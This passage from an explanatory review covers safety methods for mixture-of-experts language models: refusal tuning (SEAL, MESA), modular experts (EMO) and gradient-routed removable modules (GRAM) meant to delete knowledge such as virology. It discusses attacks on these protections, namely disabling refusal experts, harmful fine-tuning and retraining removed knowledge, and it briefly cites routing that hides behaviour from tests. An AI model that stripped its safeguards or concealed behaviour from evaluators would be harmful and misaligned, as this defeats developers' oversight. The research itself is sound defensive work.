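*MESA* gave ordinary fine-tuning a better chance by using the same 30,000 examples, half of them general instructions, and the same number of training steps for both methods. Even so, ordinary fine-tuning reduced DeepSeek-V2-Lite's GSM8K score from 56.0% to 16.2%, which suggests that the settings didn't suit the model. The paper gives one learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't describe searching for a better one, but it tried four values of α for MESA and chose between them using some of the benchmarks in the main comparison. This favours MESA, although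 the differences between the four values were mostly small.

Meng and colleagues compared SEAL with the models as released and with versions that trained routed experts, but not with preference training of the whole model. Their results show that a small correction to shared experts can reduce harmful answers. They did not test whether ordinary preference training on the same 41,251 pairs would have done better, or how much general ability the models would have lost from it.

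### From small models to deployed ones

Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, is the largest model in any of these experiments. Mistral Large 4 is about 22 times as large and Kimi K3 about 60 times. But size itself may not be a serious obstacle to running the methods. Finding the experts for RASA in Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 1.5 hours on one GPU. MESA only has to count expert use on 1,000 examples, and SEAL trains fewer parameters in its largest model than in its smallest.

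A large model's design may matter more than its size. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, so each routed expert receives under 2% of the tokens on average, compared with 12.5% in OLMoE. RASA would have to find faulty experts among many more candidates with less data on each, and more experts would be in the idle range that MESA avoids. SEAL may also work less well if the shared experts are small relative to the rest of the model, as they are in Qwen3.5.

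Deployed models have also usually had more safety training, which leaves less to gain on plain harmful requests. The original Qwen3.5 answered only 5.8% of them. Disguised requests leave more room for improvement, but SEAL lowered Qwen3.5's attack success rate on those by only 7.9 points, the smallest reduction among the four models tested.

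## Can a model be built so that dangerous abilities sit in removable parts?

Dangerous abilities can be confined to removable parts to some extent. Researchers have trained small language models that store their knowledge of a subject such as virology in a part that a developer can delete. After the deletion, the model performs about as if it had never been trained on the subject. Ordinary MoE models don't separate subjects this cleanly. It also isn't known whether the separation in the small models would survive the training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

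### Removing refusal and removing the ability

If someone disables the experts that a model needs for refusal, the model still has its dangerous knowledge and can now share it, so a removable refusal mechanism is a weakness. But if a dangerous ability is itself removable, the developer can delete it before anyone else gets the weights. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be much help to anyone trying to make one even if it never refuses.

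Removing refusal also takes less work than restoring a deleted ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that developers have struggled to make refusal and similar safeguards withstand more than a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning. Restoring a deleted ability means teaching the model the subject again, which takes suitable text and more training.

Removing dangerous abilities from a model reduces the need for refusal but doesn't eliminate it. Writing a threatening letter takes no special knowledge, so the model would still have to refuse that request.

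### Why ordinary experts make poor modules

In most models, experts don't correspond to subjects, even though they look like ready-made modules. Jiang and colleagues found this in Mixtral, and in *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report the same result for an ordinary MoE they trained. They grouped tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by how the router treated them. The clusters corresponded to surface features such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered over many clusters.

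In such a model, the same experts might process "through" in a sentence about a virus entering a cell and in a sentence about a burglar entering a house. Deleting them would damage both sentences, and keeping only the experts for nouns would leave the model unable to write either one.

Wang and colleagues measured this by deleting all but the experts most relevant to a subject. With 25% of its experts left, the ordinary MoE lost about 10 percentage points on exam questions, and with 12.5% it lost about 15. The full model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so a 15-point loss would leave it little better than guessing.

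The ordinary MoE apparently balanced its load over many documents at once, which Qiu and colleagues found encourages experts to specialise by subject. If it did, that method alone isn't enough to make experts usable as modules.

### EMO: one pool of experts per document

EMO, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley, adds one rule to training, which is that all tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool. The pool contains the experts with the highest router probabilities, averaged over all the tokens in the document.

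Suppose a layer has four experts, uses one per token and limits each document to a pool of two. For a document of two tokens, the router gives the experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first token, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for the second. The averages are 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.25, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would normally go to expert 4, but it goes to expert 2 instead. Because the tokens in a document usually concern the same subject, experts gradually form groups by subject without anyone labeling the documents.

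Wang and colleagues randomly varied the pool's size so that the model would work with subsets of different sizes. They also had to balance the load over many documents, because balancing it over only a few would have worked against the new rule.

The researchers trained EMO and the ordinary MoE on 1 trillion tokens each. Both models have 14 billion parameters and use 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 are active. The table shows EMO's scores, in percent, after the researchers deleted the experts least relevant to each subject.

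| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO lost about one point when it kept only 25% of its experts and about three when it kept 12.5%, far less than the ordinary MoE lost. On GSM8K, the ordinary MoE scored 13.9% with all its experts but only 4.9% with half of them, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent*. One example question with a few worked answers was enough to choose a good subset of EMO's experts.

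The losses are slightly larger than they sound, because the full model scores only 17.8 points above guessing on MMLU. With only 25% of the experts, it loses about 8% of that advantage, and with 12.5% it loses about 16%. The full EMO model also scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the ordinary MoE on four of five sets of benchmarks, so the rule may slightly reduce performance. EMO's subsets did worse on questions that don't belong to one subject, as one would expect if its experts had specialised.

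The new rule worked best when it applied throughout training. When Wang and colleagues introduced it only for the last 50 billion tokens, the model lost 6.9 points on MMLU when reduced to 12.5% of its experts, compared with 2.9 for EMO, which used the rule throughout. Developers might still be able to make existing MoE models somewhat more modular without retraining them from scratch.

### What EMO leaves untested

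These experiments test whether subjects, rather than refusal, can be separated. They show only that the biology experts still work without most of the others. To remove a dangerous subject, a developer needs the remaining experts to be incapable of it once the relevant ones are deleted. EMO could pass the first test and fail the second if several groups of experts had each learned some virology. A better safety test would be to delete the experts most relevant to virology, keep all the others, and check whether the model's scores fell only on virology.

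Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, or restrict access to the biomedical experts in general. They tested neither idea. If refusal sat in a separate group of experts in a chat version of EMO, a firm that kept only the mathematics experts to save memory might delete refusal by accident.

They also suggest watching which experts are active to notice odd behaviour, such as a mathematics answer that relies on experts for creative writing. However, *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* found that routing can conceal behaviour from ordinary tests.

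### GRAM: one module per category

A developer who already knows which subjects are dangerous can decide where the model stores knowledge of them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. They blocked some of the gradients, the signals that change a model's parameters during training, so that certain data could change only a chosen region of the network. They could then delete that region.

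Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed the idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The work was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. GRAM resembles an MoE but isn't one, because it has no learned router. Each feed-forward layer has a large core that is always active and a small module for each category of knowledge:

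$$y = \text{Core}(x) + \sum_i m_i\,\text{Module}_i(x)$$

The developer sets each m_i to 1 to switch a module on or to 0 to switch it off. During training, the category of the text determines which parts learn:

- On general text, the core learns. Some of the time, a random module is on and learns too, so that the core works well with or without modules.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).

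Virology knowledge therefore builds up mostly in its own module from the start of training. Earlier experiments trained selected experts on harmful data in models that had already been trained, whose experts already served other functions.

### Comparison with models that never saw the data

The most reliable way to prevent a model from learning a subject is to leave the subject out of its training data. Roland and colleagues used models trained this way as their standard. They measured performance with the compute ratio, which compares each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. The ratio is 0.6 if GRAM without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000 of 100,000.

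In their first experiment, they trained a model with 26 million parameters on 2 million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which were removable. The table gives the average compute ratios. "Adapters" are LoRA corrections added to a model trained without the removable topics. "Unlearning" means trying to erase a topic from a finished model.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
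|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Leaving out the data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The model's ratio of 0.77 on the topic it was supposed to lose is close to the 0.78 scored by models that never saw that topic. Both ratios are high because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from other stories. Turning the module off did change the model's writing. When a story began with a boy hearing a strange whirring noise, GRAM continued it with an alien if the module was on and with tiny robots if it was off.

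In a more realistic experiment, models with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM again came close to the models trained without the data. It also worked with several modules on at once, so one training run provides all 16 combinations of the four categories. Producing these combinations by leaving out data would require a separate run for each.

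Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, removing a subject put them further behind the ordinary model on that subject, and GRAM stayed close to the models trained without the data. They attribute this to small models learning mostly general language, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject. The evidence is weaker for the two largest sizes because they did only one run at each. The 5-billion-parameter model also did unusually well on the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure.

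All these results measure how well a model predicts text, not how much it would help someone do harm. Roland and colleagues also don't know how instruction training or reinforcement learning would affect the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

GRAM shows that developers can train a network to have separable parts, but sparse activation doesn't seem to be the reason it works. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an earlier design with one expert per subject and no shared core. It scored only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on the topics kept, because each expert had to learn basic language by itself. Replacing GRAM's modules with LoRA adapters made little difference when the training rules stayed the same. The results depended on a large shared core and on control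 over which parts learned from which text.

### Training the knowledge back in

Roland and colleagues also tried to restore what they had removed. In the realistic experiment, they fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from a removed category, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the models that had never seen the data, while the model that had gone through unlearning recovered most of what it had lost.

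Resistance to this test increased with model size. Anthropic interprets this as the protection becoming relatively harder and more expensive to get around. But the test used the same 500,000 tokens at every size, while the original training text grew with the model. Those tokens equalled about 22% of a category's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. At least part of the added resistance could therefore come from giving the attacker relatively less data.

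Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran the retraining for longer. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using an improved form of gradient routing to confine biology to a removable part. After they deleted that part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model. Models trained without the biology data needed 85 to 92 million, and a model that had gone through unlearning needed 13 million.

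Removing such a part can force an attacker to reteach the model much of a subject, but it can't stop someone with enough text and computing power. The virology text in the GRAM experiments came from published papers, which anyone could collect. Removal would offer more protection if the dangerous text were hard to find.

Removable parts matter most for models with public weights. AE Studio (2026) promotes GRAM as a way to delete dangerous modules before release, and claims in its press release that the removal held even when simulated attackers tried to reverse it. The removal held about as well as leaving the relevant data out of training, but some performance came back in the story experiment. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that one with more data would partly recover what was removed.

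### Knowledge with both good and harmful uses

The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so deleting a virology module would also make the model less useful to doctors and students. Roland and colleagues propose serving different versions to different people, so that a vetted laboratory gets the module but the public doesn't. This works for a company that serves its model over the internet, but not for a public model, because everyone who downloads it gets the same version.

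Vetting also can't help if the dangerous knowledge can't be separated from the chemistry or medicine that everyone needs. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate such knowledge cleanly. Their categories are whole fields, and they didn't try to separate the harmful parts of virology from the rest.

Shilov and colleagues provide some evidence that removing one subject can spare neighbouring ones. They compared their method with leaving only biology articles out of training, and with leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well. Among models that did equally well on subjects close to biology, theirs had lost more of its biology knowledge. However, their method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

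### Errors in labelling the data

Any method that treats dangerous text differently must first identify it, which is difficult across billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

Gradient routing seems to tolerate missing labels better than data filtering does. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model still learned the dangerous subjects from it, with a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and reached 0.60 after the modules were deleted. It did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. GRAM probably tolerates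 missing labels better because a module that already handles virology picks up most of what unlabelled virology papers teach.

This experiment tests the effect of missing labels but not of wrong ones. If a classifier confidently labelled a virology paper as general text, GRAM would train the core on it and usually leave the virology module off. Replacing some labels with incorrect ones, instead of removing them, would show how much damage these mistakes do.

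### Working out the missing knowledge

A capable model might also work out what it was never taught, or learn it from documents a user supplies. One reader raised this objection to a post about GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues. Someone replied that removal still helps, because the user must supply a lot of virology text and the developer can watch for it.

The second half of that reply applies only to models that a company runs itself, because nobody can monitor what people show a model on their own computers. The first half also applies to models people run themselves, but it weakens as models get better at reasoning from related knowledge. The experiments don't address this, because they measured how well fairly small models predict text, not whether a model could solve a virology problem from textbooks on biology and chemistry.

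### Choosing the categories before training

GRAM also requires developers to choose and label the categories before the most expensive stage of training. If a new danger becomes apparent a year later, the model will have no module for it. In the story experiment, Roland and colleagues increased the number of categories from 4 to 20. Performance on general topics stayed about the same, but removal became somewhat less complete, partly because each category had less text.

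Methods that let developers choose what to remove after training also have problems. Experts identified after training may be needed for other tasks, and unlearning is easy to reverse. EMO lets a developer choose a group of experts after training, but no one has shown that deleting the group removes the model's knowledge of a subject. A developer who uses GRAM could allow for unknown dangers by choosing broad categories, such as all of virology, but deleting one would remove more of the knowledge that people need for harmless work.
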